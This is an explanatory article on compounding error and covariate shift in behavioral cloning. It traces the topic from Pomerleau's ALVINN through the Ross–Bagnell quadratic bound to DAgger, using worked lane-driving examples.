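# Compounding errors and covariate shift in behavioral cloning

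## How one mistake leads a cloned policy to the next

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to copy how someone performs a task. A learning program takes a record of what the person faced and did at each moment, and fits a rule, called a policy, that reproduces their choices. The method is simple and often works, but its best-known weakness appears only when the policy acts on its own. A small mistake puts the machine in a situation slightly unlike the recorded ones, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from them. Researchers call the result compounding error, and the change in situations that causes it covariate shift.

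### Copying a driver

A careful driver is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in a lane 3.5 metres wide, with a ditch along its right side. The *state* is everything that matters for the driver's next decision, such as the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend ahead. The *action* is what the driver does in response, which here is mostly turning the wheel. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

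The driver in this example is the *expert*, the person or program whose behavior the learner copies. An expert need not be perfect, or even human. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also includes scripted controllers and previously trained policies. A *demonstration* is one recorded drive, with each state paired with the action the expert took in it. The *horizon*, H (T in older papers), is the number of decisions in the task. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) sets throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second in the CARLA simulator, so one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200.

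Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break behavioral cloning into four steps. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy (usually a neural network with adjustable parameters), chooses a loss function that measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over the recorded data. For steering, the loss might be the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's. The resulting policy is called a *clone*. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a network to label photographs, except that the input is a view of the road and the output is a steering angle.

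Before training, as Santana describes it, the program splits the demonstrations into single state-action pairs and shuffles them. The training objective therefore does not account for how each action helped to produce the next state.

### The assumption that fails

In supervised learning, a model that does well on held-out examples (recorded data kept back from training) should do about as well in use, assuming the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every input, in training and in use, is a separate draw from the same source. A photo classifier can meet this assumption because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't affect which photo comes next.

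A driving policy generally can't satisfy the assumption that its inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the learner's predictions affect its own future inputs. The clone trains on views produced by the expert's steering, but in use it sees views produced by its own. These would match if the clone copied the expert exactly, but it never does. Santana lists the reasons: the network may be too small to represent the expert's rule, the recordings are finite, sensors are noisy, commands arrive late, and the same action can have different results.

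Suppose the expert stays within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane in all the recordings. The car is 1.8 metres wide, so it has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. When the clone takes over, the following happens (the figures are invented, but the geometry is right).

1. Coming out of a bend, the clone straightens the wheel a moment too early and leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right of the road. A test on recorded data would hardly register the error.
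2. Half a degree at 15 metres per second carries the car sideways at 13 centimetres a second. Two seconds later it is 26 centimetres right of the middle, just outside the strip that the expert used, and the lane markings sit at an angle that is rare in the training data.
3. The network outputs a steering angle anyway, because a network always outputs something. With few examples near this view, the angle is a poor extrapolation, and the car now points a degree and a half to the right.
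4. The sideways drift has tripled. After one more second the car is 65 centimetres out, in a view with no counterpart in the recordings at all, and half a second after that its wheels are on the edge line.

The sequence takes three and a half seconds, or 70 decisions. Human drivers constantly make the same half-degree error and correct it by turning the wheel back. The clone fails because it lacks examples of turning the wheel back from the position it has drifted to. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this a cascade, in which a small early error leads to a state away from the demonstrations and further mistakes follow.

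How soon errors start to compound depends on how much the expert strayed and corrected. If a driver often drifts slightly and recovers, the recordings include many small recoveries, and a policy cloned from them can handle small displacements. A very steady driver's recordings cover a narrower range of positions, which surprisingly makes them less useful for training.

Mistakes can also compound when a policy receives its own previous action as an input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes such a policy driving a car. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so repeating the last action predicts the expert's behavior very well. If the clone then brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input, which leads it to brake again, and the car keeps braking.

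### What shifts, and what stays put

Covariate is the statistician's word for an input. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, give the standard definition. Write X for the input and Y for the correct response. Covariate shift is the case where

p_train(Y | X = x) = p_test(Y | X = x) for every x, while p_train(X) ≠ p_test(X).

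Under covariate shift, the right answer to each input is the same in training and in use, and only the frequencies of the inputs differ. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies the term to driving and credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

The term "covariate shift" fits the car well. At 65 centimetres right of the middle, the expert would steer gently left, both on the day of the recording and now. But the expert never reached that position, while the clone reaches it repeatedly. If the country switched to driving on the other side of the road, the right answers would change, which would be a different and in some ways worse problem. Some papers, including one by Seo and colleagues, use the term for another mismatch, in which the demonstrations were not a fair sample of the states the expert usually visits.

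Even when a state has a correct action, the training data may not contain it. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts the driving software openpilot to simulated scenes, has this problem. Once the simulated car is in a state that the human driver never visited, the human's log records a different position, time and phase of the traffic, and the training recipe uses only the log's value for the car's sideways position in the lane. Getting the missing actions generally means asking the expert for more labels.

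Covariate shift can cascade when the clone's own errors cause it, because each new error can enlarge the shift. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift, and it can happen even on the road the clone was trained on. Covariate shift alone doesn't produce a cascade. A road with unfamiliar markings also shifts the clone's inputs, but that shift is fixed from the start and need not grow.

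### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The *per-step error*, ε, is the chance that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the *expert* visits. Continuous actions such as steering angles almost never match exactly, so practitioners set a tolerance or report an average distance. A test on held-out recordings estimates only this per-step error.

Measuring the same disagreement over the states the *clone* visits may give quite a different result. It is also harder, since somebody has to run the clone and then find out what the expert would have done in each state it reached.

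*Task cost* measures what the car's owner cares about. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, each action in each state has a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy's cost is the expected total over the H decisions in a run where that policy drives. Here, a decision costs 1 if the car is outside its lane or leaving it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the clone has a per-step error rate of 0.001 and drives for one minute, or 1,200 steps. If its mistakes were independent and none affected the next decision, the expected number would be Hε = 1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2. Each mistake would be a twitch of the wheel that the next decision corrects. If each costs one unit, the costs simply add up, and the expected total is also 1.2.

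In a deliberately harsh case, by comparison, the first mistake puts the car where no view is familiar, and every later decision is wrong. The chance that the first mistake has happened by decision t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all 1,200 decisions gives about 502 wrong ones. The clone has the same ε in both cases and would get the same score on held-out data.

The last two numbers differ in a third case. The clone's first mistake puts the car in the ditch, where the clone holds the brake, as the expert would. The car stays in the ditch for the rest of the minute, even though the clone's actions all match the expert's during that time.

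| One minute of driving, ε = 0.001 | Independent mistakes | First mistake, then lost | First mistake, then in the ditch with the brake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the expert's states | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Error on the clone's own states | 0.1% | 42% | 0.06% |
| Expected task cost (maximum 1,200) | 1.2 | 502 | 502 |

*Compounding error* is the error in execution beyond the sum of the per-step errors measured on expert data. It arises because each mistake makes later ones more likely or larger, and it is the excess in the middle column. The last column has almost no compounding error, but its outcome is equally bad because a single mistake there does so much harm. Over half a minute, the independent clone makes 0.6 mistakes and the lost one about 149, so doubling the drive doubles the independent clone's mistakes and more than triples the lost one's.

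Real clones fall somewhere between these columns. One bad decision lasting a twentieth of a second doesn't put a car in a ditch, and most clones recover from some of their errors.

### Open loop and closed loop

An agent acts in *closed loop* when it takes a fresh observation before each action, and in *open loop* when it acts without new observations, like a driver who looks at the road, then shuts their eyes and steers from memory for a second. Closing the loop normally helps an agent correct its errors, and Gammelli and colleagues describe it as the source of corrective feedback. A good driver, for example, uses each new view to correct the last mistake. But when a cloned policy is outside its training data, the observation that results from one mistake can lead it to make another. Some roboticists therefore let a policy carry out several actions per observation, which, as *Revisiting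 Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, gives one decision fewer chances to disrupt the next.

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" also describe tests. An open-loop test compares the policy's actions on recorded views with the expert's, while a closed-loop test lets the policy drive. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, the policy's actions don't affect what comes next, so these tests can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

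*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a weak correlation between prediction accuracy and driving quality across a varied set of networks trained for simulated city driving. A network with very low prediction error could still drive catastrophically badly. In the more recent *Lao Siji* experiments, a version trained longer on recorded driving had the lowest open-loop error of its family, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because of a failure that was the car's fault. The change in its average score was too small to distinguish from noise.

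Open-loop tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on two driving benchmarks, NAVSIM (open loop) and Bench2Drive (closed loop). NAVSIM's combined score, which includes measures such as route progress and collisions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance, though some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. That correlation is based on only eight methods. Earlier work cited in the paper found no reliable correlation between closed-loop performance and plain distance from the human's path.

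Drift explains only part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the difference between the expert's states and the policy's own as one of several causes. Open-loop scores also penalize a policy for passing a parked van on a good line that the human driver didn't take, and they usually leave out how other traffic would react. A poor closed-loop result after a good open-loop one is therefore a reason to suspect compounding error, but it doesn't prove it.

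### Two questions

The harsh case above assumes that a cloned policy never recovers once it goes off course, and both its error and its cost follow from that assumption. Ross and colleagues give a worst case in which error grows with the square of the horizon H. Error may usually grow more slowly, and its actual growth rate depends on the task, the training and the kind of action.

Drift can affect an agent in different ways. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, lists collision and rollover among the consequences. The car that Spencer and colleagues describe also drifts, but it ends up stationary with its brakes on.

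## 1988–2010: From a road-following network to the quadratic bound

Dean Pomerleau encountered compounding error in the late 1980s, while training a neural network to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Spencer and colleagues credit him with first observing feedback-driven covariate shift in imitation learning. By 1990 he had a practical remedy. Mathematical results from 2006 and 2010 later showed how badly a cloned policy can perform without such a remedy.

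### ALVINN

Pomerleau's 1988 NIPS paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) describes a network that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevy van with a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads at many positions and angles. On new pictures of the same kind, the network's steering was within two steps of the right answer, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of a university campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

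Generating the pictures took about six hours of computer time, and Pomerleau expected multi-lane and off-road scenes to need prohibitively complex generators. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) replaced the generated pictures with live camera images from a van driven by a person. The network is trained to output the direction in which the person is steering at that moment. Pomerleau called this training "on-the-fly". It is behavioral cloning, except that the training happens during the drive.

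The 1990 network is tiny by today's standards. Its input is a 30 by 32 pixel image, or 960 numbers. These feed 5 hidden units, which feed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The program finds the most active output unit and steers towards the center of mass of the activity around it, which can fall between two units.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) sets the training target for a unit at distance d from the correct steering direction to e^(−d²/10). Units close to the correct direction should be almost fully active, and units further away progressively less so. A slightly different view of the road then requires only a slightly different output, which makes the rule easier to learn than one that switches a single unit off and its neighbor on.

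Pomerleau saw two problems with learning from a live driver. First, a person steers down the center of the road, so the network gets no examples of returning to the center after straying. He had already written in 1988 that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. Second, a long straight stretch near the end of training gives the network a run of nearly identical examples, and it "forgets" how to take a curve.

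### Computing the views the driver never had

To fix this, Pomerleau calculated what the camera would have shown if the van had been in the wrong place and what the driver should have done there. Each round of training had five steps.

1. The computer takes the current camera image, shrinks it to 30 by 32 pixels and notes the driver's steering direction.
2. It makes 14 altered copies of the image. In the 1990 paper, each copy shows the road as if the van were displaced by a random distance of up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. In the 1991 paper there is no turning, and the program makes seven copies to the left and seven to the right at intervals of 0.25 metres. Pixels at the bottom of the image, which show nearby ground, move further than pixels at the top, as they would if the van had really moved.
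3. For each copy, it calculates a new steering direction. A simple steering model supplies the direction that would cancel the added displacement and bring the van to the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver was already heading for.
4. It puts the 15 examples (the original and its 14 copies) into a store of 200, where they replace 15 old ones.
5. It trains the network once on all 200 examples and takes the next image.

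The correction in step 3 is geometric. Suppose the van is one metre to the right of the center of a straight road and parallel to it, and the target is the point on the center line 7 metres ahead, the distance Pomerleau used for the simulated roads of 1988. The circular arc that starts in the van's direction and passes through the target has a radius of (7² + 1²)/(2 × 1) = 25 metres. That view is therefore labeled with a left turn of radius 25 metres, even though the driver never made that turn.

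The network needed about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, which covers some 540 metres of road. The program made 750 examples from only 50 real images from this drive.

Pomerleau used the store of 200 examples to deal with repetition, and he tried two rules for choosing which ones to discard. In 1990, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so examples from straight stretches replaced each other and not those from curves. In 1991, the program discarded the ten examples on which the network had the lowest error and five more at random. The network could not learn the driver's momentary steering mistakes, so without the random removals those examples would have stayed in the store and gradually filled it.

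### How far it drove, and what it needed

The 1990 networks drove at up to 20 miles per hour, which was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven it. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or reached a difficult intersection. At 25 images per second, half a mile at full speed is about 2,250 decisions in a row. Neither the 1990 nor the 1991 paper reports a run without the altered images, so these drives do not show how much those images contributed to the success.

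One failure had a different cause. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a clear ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When he examined the hidden units, he found that they detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch. Altered images could not have revealed this, because the ditch moves with the road in every copy and still predicts the steering perfectly.

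Fast training also left out rare events. A typical four-minute session includes few passing cars, if any, and a network trained without them could steer erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, modeled the appearance of such scenes and added the modeled scenes to the training examples. After training on a two-mile stretch of highway, a network drove 21.2 miles on its own at up to 55 miles per hour, which takes at least 23 minutes. The publisher's description of Pomerleau (1993), *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, lists the same distance, "in traffic", as the world record for uninterrupted driving by an autonomous robot.

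This worked because driving on a road is unusually easy to model mathematically. Pomerleau knew the camera's height and angle, so he could work out the view from a metre to the side. The calculation assumes the scene is a flat plane, which is nearly true of a road but not of a hill or an oncoming truck. He also knew roughly how the van responded to steering, so he could derive the right action in the displaced position from the driver's action in the original one. Later driving networks got the displaced views from real off-centre cameras. Few other tasks have such a formula. For example, if a robot drops a cup, shifting the last image won't produce the action that picks it up.

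According to Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, Pomerleau managed the shift that a learner causes in its own inputs by combining synthetic examples, training during the drive and an emphasis on hard cases. But successful drives don't guarantee success on the next road. A guarantee required working out how much damage a given per-step error can do.

### Mistakes in a sequence

Kääriäinen gave an early answer in 2006, for a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training, the program receives the correct previous item as its input and predicts the next one with error rate ε. In use, it receives its own previous prediction. Ross and colleagues report his formula for the number of mistakes to expect over a sequence of length H:

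H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

A simple process gives exactly this number. Suppose each item is either 0 or 1, the correct sequence is all zeros, and the program should learn the rule "repeat the previous item". At each step, the program instead flips the previous item with probability ε. After one flip, it keeps repeating 1, which follows the rule but gives the wrong answer, until another flip returns it to 0. The chance that item t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing this from t = 1 to H gives the formula.

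For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the power (0.98)^101 is about 0.13, and the formula gives 50 − 0.87/0.04 + 0.5, or about 29 mistakes. If the errors were independent and did not affect later items, there would be one mistake.

| Length H, with ε = 0.01 | Independent errors (Hε) | Kääriäinen's example | H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

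Doubling the length from 10 to 20 items multiplies the number of mistakes by about 3.6, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth would give. Over much longer sequences the growth becomes linear, because the program's answers are then no better than coin flips and about half are wrong. Growth is quadratic only while a first mistake is still fairly unlikely.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, extended the analysis from sequences to agents that act in a world. Write J for a policy's task cost, with each decision again costing between 0 and 1. If a clone has per-step error ε, then

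J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε.

The short proof starts with an imagined case in which the expert and the clone drive identical cars along the same road, with the same gusts of wind and the same traffic.

1. Let ε_t be the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at decision t, in the states the expert reaches at that point. The per-step error ε is the average of these H numbers, so they add up to Hε.
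2. Until the first disagreement, the two cars are in the same state. For the first disagreement to come at decision t, the clone must therefore disagree in a state that the expert also reaches at t, and the chance of that is at most ε_t.
3. Adding up over all H decisions, the chance of any disagreement during the run is at most Hε.
4. If there is none, the two runs cost the same. If there is one, the clone's run costs at most H, since each decision costs at most 1. The expert's run costs at least 0, so the difference is at most H.
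5. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Hε × H = H²ε.

Step 4 of the proof is pessimistic because it assumes the maximum loss, H, for any run with a mistake, however late the mistake comes and whatever the clone does afterwards. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) refines the bound slightly by taking the timing into account. If the clone has the same error rate ε at every step, a mistake at step h can spoil only the H − h decisions that follow, and the sum over all steps is εH(H − 1)/2. This is about half the original bound, but it still grows with the square of H.

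Ross and Bagnell built a small example showing that a clone can do as badly as H²ε. The clone's cost in this example is (1 − εH) × J(expert) + H²ε, so it incurs the maximum cost, H, with probability εH and the expert's cost otherwise. If the expert's cost is zero, the extra cost is exactly H²ε.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, works through a three-state version of this, with rewards in place of costs. The expert moves from a starting state to a good state on the first step and stays there, earning 1 at each step. The clone makes the same first move with probability 1 − Hε. Otherwise it goes to a bad state that the expert never visits, and because it has no examples there, it picks the action that keeps it there. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone gets the first decision wrong 10% of the time and the other 99 decisions on the expert's path right, so its average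 error on the expert's states is 0.1%, as required. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 units of reward, close to H²ε = 10, because all of its error falls on the first decision, where a mistake affects the most later steps.

The quadratic loss can appear even when the clone stays in familiar states. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example with a start state and two end states that cannot be left. The expert reaches the better end state 90% of the time, and the clone reaches it 85% of the time. Both end states are in the demonstrations, and later actions make no difference. The example has no fixed horizon. Instead, it discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. With γ = 0.99, equivalent to about 100 steps, the clone loses 9.9 units because of a small disagreement on a single decision. As with the car in the ditch with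 its brakes on, the loss grows because the mistake is permanent, even though it leads to no others.

The bound also depends on how mistakes are scored. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from counting that mistake again at every later step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks that simply succeed or fail. A failed run then counts as 1 however early it went wrong, and the bound shrinks to order Hε. In Janson's example, the clone fails in 10% of runs, and Hε is 0.1. The clone behaves the same way under both scoring methods. How often a robot fails its task may therefore grow linearly with H, while the time it spends stuck grows quadratically.

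### What a worst case predicts

The theorem gives an upper bound on the extra cost for every task and clone that meet its assumptions. A particular clone may fall far below this bound, and its cost need not quadruple when the task doubles in length. The examples show only that ε and H alone are not enough to prove a tighter bound. That requires further information, such as how the clone learned or how easy it is to recover from a mistake in the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is among the later papers that reexamined how the cost of cloning depends on the horizon.

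The quadratic bound, H²ε, is often too high to be useful. A run of H decisions can contain at most H bad ones, so the bound tells us nothing when ε is larger than 1/H. The one-minute drive in the previous section had H = 1,200 and ε = 0.001, which gives a bound of 1,440 extra bad decisions, more than the drive's total number of decisions. To guarantee at most 12 extra bad decisions in that minute, ε would have to be about 0.0000083, or one disagreement in 120,000 decisions. At 20 decisions per second, that is one disagreement in every 100 minutes of expert driving, and measuring a rate that low would take many hours of held-out recordings.

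ALVINN's first version was wrong on about 10% of new simulated pictures, if a miss by more than two steering steps counts as an error. With ε = 0.1, the quadratic bound is uninformative for any drive longer than ten decisions, yet the van completed its 400 metres. The comparison is loose, since those pictures were not a sample of an expert's drive. The van succeeded despite such errors because a slightly wrong turn of the wheel does almost no harm at walking pace, and the network had trained on many off-center views.

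Bagnell suggests reading H as an effective horizon, roughly how long one mistake continues to have consequences, rather than the literal number of decisions. If the effects of any mistake in the one-minute drive die out within two seconds, or 40 decisions, the drive can be treated roughly as 30 separate tasks of 40 decisions each. The bound for each task is 40² × 0.001 = 1.6, and the total is 48. That is still far above the 1.2 mistakes that independent errors would give, but much more useful than the 1,440 from treating the drive as one task. The total now grows in proportion to the length of the drive, because a longer drive only adds more two-second pieces.

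Some clones fail badly in practice. Bagnell describes one that learned a simple linear rule for steering in a video racing game from a person's play. It left the road three or four times per lap. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so it had not just memorized its examples. A linear rule was adequate for the task, and more demonstrations never got rid of the failures. This is good evidence for a harmful mismatch between the states the expert visited and those the clone visited. It doesn't test the square law, which would require varying the length of the task and measuring how the clone's total error grows.

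### Two early remedies

Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods in the same 2010 paper. In both, the learner acts during training and the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches, so they are forms of interactive imitation learning. Unlike Pomerleau's image shifting, they need no formula for the right correction, because the expert provides it.

*Forward training* uses a separate policy for each decision in the task. Bagnell explains it as a driving lesson. The teacher drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the teacher's first decision. On the next set of drives, that policy makes the first decision, the teacher takes over, and the learner trains a second policy on the teacher's next decision. Then the learner makes the first two decisions before the teacher takes over, and so on to the end of the task. If an early policy tends to leave the car too far right,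 the teacher takes over there and steers back, and the next policy learns to do the same. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will encounter in use.

The guarantee for this method depends on recoverability, u, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove it by starting with a run in which the expert makes every decision and replacing the expert with the learner one decision at a time. Each replacement introduces a mistake with some probability, and the mistake adds at most u, since the expert handles everything after it. If the average of those probabilities is ε, now measured on the learner's own states, the H replacements together add at most uHε:

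J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uHε.

For a car that drifts a little in a wide lane, u is small and does not depend on the length of the drive, so the extra cost grows only linearly. Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues compare a wrong step on a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. On the ridge, even an expert cannot undo the step, so u may be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again.

Forward training needs too many policies. One minute of driving at 20 decisions per second requires 1,200 of them, trained in order. If each needs a hundred examples from a hundred fresh drives, that makes 120,000 drives averaging half a minute, or about 1,000 hours on the road to learn one minute of driving. The engineer can't stop early, because a half-finished set has no policy for the second half of the task. The method also doesn't apply to tasks with no fixed length.

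SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) gradually moves control from the expert to a mixture of learned policies, any of which can act at any step. In the first round, the expert makes every decision and the learner trains an ordinary clone. In the second, the system chooses at random who makes each decision, picking the clone with a small probability α and the expert otherwise. The learner trains a second policy on the states this mixture reaches and adds it to the mixture, where it acts with probability α(1 − α). Later rounds repeat the process, and after n rounds the expert acts with probability (1 − α)^n. When that probability is small enough, the engineer removes the expert and scales up the probabilities of the learned policies so that they sum to 1.

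With α = 0.1, for example, the expert's share falls to 90% after one round, 81% after two and just under 10% after 22. The learned policies receive shares of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, so the earliest have the most influence. The original clone, which trained only on the expert's own states, has the largest share, about 11% once the expert is removed.

Ross and Bagnell showed that SMILe can keep the extra cost growing nearly in proportion to H on some classes of problems. However, that guarantee requires α to be of order 1/H² and the number of rounds to be of order H² log H. For the one-minute drive, that is about ten million rounds of driving and retraining, ignoring constant factors. Ross and Bagnell did report better performance with their methods on two video games, Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and Mario Bros., where it was a near-optimal planning program. But the finished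 SMILe policy still chooses at random among networks of unequal quality at every decision, and Ross and colleagues warned a year later that such a controller may be unstable.

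## 2011: DAgger, training on the states the learner reaches

In 2011, Ross and colleagues published DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which avoids the drawbacks of both forward training and SMILe by training a single policy that always chooses the same action for the same observation. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action to take, and DAgger retrains the policy on all the expert's labels so far.

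### The algorithm

The store of examples starts empty. Round i has five steps.

1. The system sets β_i, the expert's share of the driving. At each decision it carries out the expert's action with probability β_i and the current policy's action otherwise. In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert does all the driving.
2. The system drives one or more runs of H decisions this way and records every state it reaches.
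3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would take there, whoever was driving at the time.
4. The program adds the new state-action pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. The program trains the next policy on the whole store by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the engineer tests all the policies on validation data and keeps the best one.

Only the first round is behavioral cloning. From the second round on, DAgger adds the expert's answers to the dataset, but they don't affect the car while the policy is driving.

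Mixing in the expert after the first round is optional. It can help because an early policy makes many mistakes and may spend its runs in states that a better policy would never reach. The guarantee only requires that the average of the β values over all rounds shrink to zero. An engineer can halve the expert's share each round. The simplest version drops it to zero from the second round and has no settings to tune.

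### Two rounds in a lane

This example reuses the earlier car, which makes 20 decisions a second and has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. The numbers are again invented.

In round one, the expert drives for a minute. The program stores 1,200 views with the expert's steering, all from within 20 centimetres of the middle, and trains a first policy on them.

In round two, that policy drives for a minute in a simulator. The expert watches the same view and turns a wheel whose movements are recorded but don't steer the car. After a bend the car drifts right. At 26 centimetres from the middle, the policy steers slightly further right while the expert turns left. The program records the expert's left turn as the car continues right. At 65 centimetres the expert is turning harder to the left, and the program records that too. When the car crosses the edge line, the simulator puts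 it back in the middle and the minute continues. By the end, the dataset holds 2,400 examples, and perhaps 400 of them show how to steer back from positions the expert never drove through.

The program now trains a second policy on all 2,400 examples. This policy turns back at 26 centimetres, but it may turn too sharply and cross to the left side of the lane, where there are few examples. A third round would collect labels there.

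DAgger keeps the old examples in its dataset so that the policy doesn't forget how to drive in the middle of the lane. This also makes training steadier. If every round adds the same number of examples, the tenth round supplies 10% of the dataset so far and the hundredth supplies 1%, so, as Bagnell and colleagues explain, the policy should eventually change very little from round to round.

### Learning without regret

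DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions without assuming that the data come from a fixed source. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, then sees a loss function that assigns a penalty to every possible policy, and incurs the penalty for its choice. The loss functions may change in any way between rounds, and an opponent may even choose them.

No learner can guarantee a small total penalty under such conditions, so the theory uses *regret*, the learner's average penalty minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight and used in every round. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret approaches zero or falls below it as the number of rounds grows.

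For example, suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain each morning, and the penalty is the squared difference from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it stays dry. The weather alternates between dry and wet, starting dry. With hindsight, the best fixed forecast is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25 a day. The forecaster starts at 0.5 and afterwards states the fraction of past days that were wet, which is the fixed forecast that would have had the lowest total penalty so far. On the second day the forecast is 0, it rains, and the penalty is 1. But later days change the fraction less, and the average regret per day falls from about 0.12 after 10 days to 0.018 after 100. This strategy of choosing whatever would have done best so far is called *follow the leader*.

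DAgger fits this framework as follows.

1. In round i the learner commits to policy π_i, and running it produces a certain distribution of states.
2. The round's loss function, ℓ_i(π), is the average error of any policy π, measured against the expert's labels on those states.
3. The penalty the learner pays is ℓ_i(π_i), the error of π_i on the states that π_i itself reaches. Behavioral cloning never measures this quantity.
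4. Retraining on the whole store picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, so DAgger is a form of follow the leader.

Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on the pooled states of all N rounds, and let γ_N be a bound on the regret. By the definition of regret,

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The left side is the average error of the policies DAgger produced, each measured on its own states. At least one policy must be no worse than this average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. γ_N becomes negligible with enough rounds.

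If the expert still takes some of the actions after round one, the collected states don't exactly match those the learner would reach on its own, and the bound gains an extra term. This term begins to shrink once β, the expert's share of the actions, falls below 1/H, where H is the horizon. For a horizon of 1,200, β crosses that threshold in round 12 if it halves each round, but not until round 69 if it falls by a tenth each round.

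### From error to cost

The argument for forward training turns this error into task cost, since it needs only an error rate measured on the learner's own states. Let J_t be the expected cost of a run in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's cost, J_H is the learner's, and

J(learner) − J(expert) = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_H − J_(H−1)).

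The two runs in each difference, J_t − J_(t−1), differ only in who makes decision t. The learner disagrees with the expert there with probability ε_t, and a disagreement adds at most u, the recoverability of the task. Each difference is therefore at most uε_t, and the whole sum gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uHε,

where ε is the average of the ε_t.

The DAgger proof defines the error rate over states the learner reaches, so the rate still applies after a mistake, unlike in the proof for cloning. The two values of ε are therefore measured on different states. DAgger's can be larger for the same kind of policy because a single network has to fit the expert's actions both in the middle of the lane and at its edges.

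### How much one mistake can cost

The exact definition of u uses the *cost-to-go*, Q(s, a), which is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert make every decision after that. Recoverability is the largest possible value of

Q(s, a) − Q(s, the expert's action)

over all actions and all the states the learner can reach. It depends on the task and on the expert's skill at getting out of trouble, and it doesn't depend on how the learner trains.

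The table shows what this means for the one-minute drive, with an error rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states.

| Effect of one wrong action if the expert then takes over | u | Bound on extra cost, uHε |
|---|---|---|
| Wide road: one decision out of the lane | 1 | 1.2 |
| Slippery road: two seconds out of the lane | 40 | 48 |
| Cliff edge: the rest of the minute lost | 1,200 | 1,440 |

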